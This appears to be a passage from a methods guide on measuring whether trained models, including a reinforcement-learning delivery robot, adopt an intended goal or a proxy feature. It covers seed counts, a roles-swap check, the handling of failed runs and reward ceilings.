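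Experiments need far fewer runs when the runs give similar scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that with a standard deviation of five percentage points between runs, detecting a five-point difference between two training methods takes 16 runs of each, and detecting a two-point difference takes 99. For all-or-nothing runs, the standard deviation is about ten times as large, so detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,600 runs of each. Even for a large model, scores can vary substantially between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between seeds when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, and calculates that detecting even its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version.

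### Exchanging the roles

The reversal check on image classifiers swapped which cue was stronger. The five pairs already cover that, so the designers now repeat the whole procedure with the intended and proxy features swapped, making the product list the goal and the refund request the proxy.

This changes none of the training labels, because the data are fully ambiguous. In a faultless experiment, each relative codelength must therefore become its reciprocal, a must change from −0.4 to +0.4, and b must remain 1. The pair that Cruz and colleagues measured in both roles roughly passes the codelength part of this test, since the reciprocal of 0.19 is about 5.3 and they measured 5.64.

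If a were −0.4 both times, the model would be favouring whatever the designers had called the proxy, and the cause would have to be their procedure. For example, they might have adjusted the learning rate until the model did well on one of the two single-feature controls. Intermediate results can be split into two effects. If a is −0.4 at first and +0.3 after the exchange, the preference for product lists over meanings is half the difference, 0.35, and the effect of the roles is half the sum, −0.05.

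### Failed and undecided runs

The designers should define a failed run before they look at the disagreement test, for example as one with less than 98% accuracy on new ambiguous messages. Both features give the same answers on those messages, so the rule doesn't directly favour either, though training may still fail more often when the model is learning one than the other.

Suppose the designers had to start 66 runs at a ratio of 1 to get 60 successful ones, and 40% of the successful runs followed the intended feature. That share would fall to 36% if all six failed runs would otherwise have followed the proxy, and rise to 45% if all six would have followed the intended feature. The designers should report this range along with the number of failures for each pair.

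In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show why an average is not enough. They replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights 80 times, each time retraining the model on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models formed two groups, one that answered almost no questions correctly and one that scored at or above chance. In related experiments, they reported the share of successful runs separately from the average score of those runs, since either can change without the other.

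Some runs never settle on one rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, on examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They used 50 seeds for each mixture of training data. Runs with stable behaviour ended at either 0% or 100% on the disagreement test. Others swung between the two rules during training, even though their accuracy on ambiguous examples remained stable. The designers should therefore fix the stopping point in advance and report how much each run's choices changed late in training.

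A score of 50% can also come from a combined rule, such as accepting only refund requests about products on list A, so the designers should report the scores for the two kinds of test message separately.

### With a reinforcement-learning agent

Codelength leaves out the delivery robot's exploration, so the designers would also count the training steps the robot needs to learn each goal alone. Dividing the proxy's count by the intended goal's gives a second measure of relative difficulty, and they can fit the same kind of curve to it as to the relative codelength. If the preference at equal difficulty differs substantially between the two measures, they should report that it depends on the measure.

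Experimenters also have to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. The robot's reward for deliveries in the disagreement test cannot separate the two, because a robot that gets stuck earns as little as one that skilfully enters every green door. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also recorded how much reward their agents would have earned for the proxy goal. Some of their test mazes were unsolvable, so even a perfect agent could not have earned the full reward. To estimate the highest reward they could expect, they used agents trained only on levels that separated the goals.

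Reinforcement learning may also need more runs. Cruz and colleagues found that rewards on prompts with both features or neither varied more than errors had in Lovering and colleagues' supervised experiments, probably because the best policy was harder to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports splitting ten runs of one algorithm, which differed only in their seed, into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to calculate the number of runs in advance, but warn that the error rates can be wrong when the data violate the test's assumptions. Results that fall into two clusters violate the common assumption of a bell curve, so the robot's designers should first run a small pilot to check for this.
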